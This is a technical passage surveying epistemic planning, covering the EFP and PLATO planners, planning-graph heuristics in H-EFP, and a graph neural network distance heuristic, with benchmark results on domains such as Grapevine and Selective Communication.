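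The same paper introduces PLATO, a planner written in answer set programming. In this language, the programmer states rules and constraints instead of a sequence of steps. Fabiano used this rule-based form to prove that PLATO follows the definition of its action language, and then checked EFP's results against PLATO's. An independent check is valuable given the wrong plans of 2018.

### Why classical heuristics do not carry over

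Fabiano argued in 2019 that planners for unrestricted beliefs needed heuristics, because they could find only plans that were very short by classical standards.

Classical heuristics that ignore deletions rely on impossible states, such as one in which the father is at the post office and also still at home. Given a set containing both atoms, a classical planner can still check which actions apply and which goals are true, and each added atom can only bring it closer to a solution.

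Epistemic states have no direct counterpart to such a set. Before Anne looks at the coin, she considers tails possible, and afterwards she knows that it shows heads. A relaxed state would have to make both statements true, but no Kripke model does, since knowing heads means not considering tails possible. Keeping all the old arrows does not help either, because Anne learns which side is up by losing an arrow. If actions could only remove arrows, nobody could become uncertain, and the planner could not plan a deception.

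Translations that treat each belief as a separate atom avoid this problem, but they can miss conclusions, as in the post office example.

The 2018 version of EFP used an epistemic planning graph. An ordinary planning graph alternates between levels of atoms and levels of actions. It starts with the atoms that are true now, adds every action whose preconditions are among them, then adds the effects of those actions, and repeats this until the goals appear. The number of levels is an estimate of the distance to the goal. The epistemic version uses partial Kripke models instead of sets of atoms to estimate how soon a belief formula can become true.

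H-EFP, a 2024 version of the planner, offers several heuristics based on this idea. One builds the graph once, scores each belief formula by its distance from the goal level, and rates a state by the sum of its formulas' scores. Another repeats this procedure from every state, which takes longer but accounts for the current situation. A third also builds a new graph from each state, but uses only the graph's length. H-EFP also has a much simpler heuristic that counts how many parts of the goal are already true.

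### Learning to estimate the distance

Briglia and colleagues train a graph neural network to estimate how many actions separate an epistemic state from the nearest state that satisfies the goal. Such a network can process graphs of any size. It gives each world a list of numbers, then updates the list twice using the lists of neighbouring worlds and the labels on the arrows between them. Because there are only two updates, a world's list reflects its surroundings only up to two arrows away. The network then averages the lists of all the worlds and converts the average into an estimated distance.

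The training data come from small planning tasks that a program can explore in advance. The program searches depth-first for goal states, then works backwards to record how far every other state is from the nearest goal state. An exhaustive search is usually impossible, since ten actions and a depth of 25 would give up to 10²⁵ nodes. The program therefore skips branches at random, tries actions in random order and stops after a set number of nodes. It can miss shorter routes, so some recorded distances are too long.

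One run can produce tens of thousands of examples because each state counts as an example. Briglia and colleagues discard states from which the search found no route to the goal. They also cap each distance to the goal at half of the data, because examples close to the goal would otherwise greatly outnumber distant ones. Generating the data takes about 15 minutes per set-up, and training takes 10 minutes to 3 hours.

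The network also needs the goal as input. When Briglia and colleagues trained it on states alone, it learned distances that were useful only for tasks with the same goal. They therefore add a second graph that represents the structure of the goal formula and uses the same agent labels as the epistemic state.

### Three ways to encode a world

The network needs a numerical description of each world, and Briglia and colleagues compared three:

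- **Consecutive numbers.** Worlds receive the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order in which the planner first encounters them. This is cheap, but the same world can have different numbers in different runs.
- **Hashes.** A standard function converts the facts in a world into a number, together with a counter that distinguishes worlds with the same facts. The number is the same in every run, but two worlds that differ in a single fact can have completely unrelated numbers.
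- **Bit patterns.** Each fact has its own bit, so similar worlds have similar descriptions. The network needs more training data and more time to process them.

The three encodings performed similarly on 79 tasks, including those used for training. The figures for states and time are averages over the middle half of the tasks that all three solved.

| Encoding | Tasks solved | States expanded | Time |
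|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers | 74 | 87 | 2.4 s |
| Hashes | 75 | 45 | 0.9 s |
| Bit patterns | 75 | 55 | 1.1 s |

Hashes performed slightly better even though they hide the similarity between worlds, so the network may depend more on the shape of the graph than on the facts in individual worlds.

How the planner uses the estimate matters far more than the encoding. With hashes, it solved 75 of the 79 tasks when it added the number of actions already taken to the estimate, but only 49 when it always continued from the state with the lowest estimated distance. Without the action count, the search can follow a misleading estimate for a very long time. It returned a plan of 1,586 actions for one task that eight actions can solve.

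### Fewer states, but not more solved tasks

Briglia and colleagues used deep, a new implementation of EFP, to compare the network with breadth-first search. Both methods contracted states and skipped repeated ones, and each had ten minutes per task. For each domain, they trained a separate network on a few tasks and tested it on others. Each cell of the table gives the number for the network first, then the number for breadth-first search. States and times are again averages over the middle half of the tasks that both solved.

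| Domain (test tasks) | Tasks solved | States expanded | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Line (7) | 6 / 6 | 10 / 14 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| Collaboration and Communication (18) | 18 / 18 | 65 / 610 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Coin in the Box (3) | 3 / 3 | 75 / 102 | 0.28 / 0.12 |
| Grapevine (12) | 8 / 10 | 157 / 448 | 6.5 / 5.1 |
| Selective Communication (20) | 19 / 19 | 49 / 114 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| The same with useless extra actions (6) | 5 / 5 | 6,188 / 7,918 | 38 / 42 |
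| All (66) | 59 / 61 | 64 / 242 | 1.0 / 0.9 |

The network reduces the number of expanded states in every domain, but the planner solves two fewer tasks and takes about as long. The network helps most in the Collaboration and Communication domains. On one task, breadth-first search expanded 1,601 states in 22 seconds, while the planner with the network found a plan after expanding 20 states in 1.2 seconds. That plan had nine actions, three more than the minimum, because the network's estimates do not guarantee shortest plans.

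The network can also make a fairly easy task unsolvable within the time limit. Breadth-first search found a five-action Grapevine plan in two seconds, but the search with the network ran for ten minutes without finding one. Briglia and colleagues explain that Grapevine has few solutions, so small errors in the estimates can misdirect the search, and that similar-looking states may need very different plans. In Assembly Line, the tasks differ only in the depth of their conditions, which gives the network little to learn from.

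A network trained on just two domains (Collaboration and Communication, and Grapevine) also expanded fewer states than breadth-first search on a test set that included unfamiliar domains, typically 288 compared with 389. Both methods solved 55 of the 59 tasks, but the network was slower, taking 4.1 seconds compared with 1.4 for breadth-first search.

The network is slow because the planner evaluates one state at a time, which raises the time per expanded state from about 3.6 to 14.3 milliseconds. Briglia and colleagues project that evaluating 32 states together would reduce the typical time from 4.1 to 1.1 seconds. Even then, the 3.6 milliseconds of other work per state would limit a search to about 280 states per second.

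The comparison with the H-EFP heuristics used a larger set of 75 tasks and the network trained on two domains.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 64 |
| Breadth-first search | 64 |
| Planning graph, formulas scored again for every state | 62 |
| Number of goal parts already true | 58 |
| Planning graph, length only | 54 |
| Planning graph, formulas scored once | 37 |

None of the heuristics solved more tasks than breadth-first search, but counting the parts of the goal that are already true was much faster on some tasks. For one six-action Grapevine plan, this heuristic needed 7 states and 2.3 seconds, while breadth-first search needed 4,066 states and 41 seconds, and the network needed 6,790 states and more than five minutes. It also solved two Grapevine tasks with five agents on which breadth-first search and the network both timed out. On many Selective Communication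 tasks, it found no plan in ten minutes, even where breadth-first search took a fraction of a second. Agents in these tasks may have to walk through several rooms before any part of the goal becomes true, and until then the count can't guide the search.

The methods fail on different tasks, so combining them should help. Running breadth-first search and the counting heuristic side by side would solve at least 66 of the 75 tasks. Briglia and colleagues also see their network as an addition to such a combination, not a replacement for the other heuristics.

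### Comparing these sizes with classical planning

Epistemic planners are hard to compare because they use different input languages. *E-PDDL* (2021) proposed a common language with a parser that produces input for two planners, one of which is EFP. The language covers only sensing, announcements and actions that change facts, because EFP could not process other types of action at the time. EFP 2.0 has since gained an experimental mode for user-defined event models. The epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition has a different official language, the Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language.

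Classical planners search much larger tasks. Two epistemic tasks translated into classical ones, a rescue task with a 73-action plan and a muddy children puzzle with about 60,000 atoms, each took less than two seconds to search. By contrast, the EFP tasks described here have at most 16 facts, and the tasks tested by Briglia and colleagues need at most 17 actions.

These tasks differ, however. In a translated task, an atom may stand for a belief about a belief, while EFP's 16 facts can produce infinitely many epistemic states. The translations also exclude some beliefs or secret actions that EFP can represent. Breadth-first search finds a shortest plan, which is often harder than finding any plan.

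Grapevine allows a more direct comparison because both approaches can express it. On the tasks that Muise and colleagues chose, their translation was usually much faster than EFP 2.0. Fabiano tested a different version with 4 agents, 16 facts and 32 actions, and varied the depth of the beliefs that the translation had to cover. For a three-action plan, the translation took 9 seconds at depth 2 and 53 minutes at depth 4, and it did not finish at depth 5. EFP 2.0 took 22 seconds at every depth because it does not list beliefs in advance.
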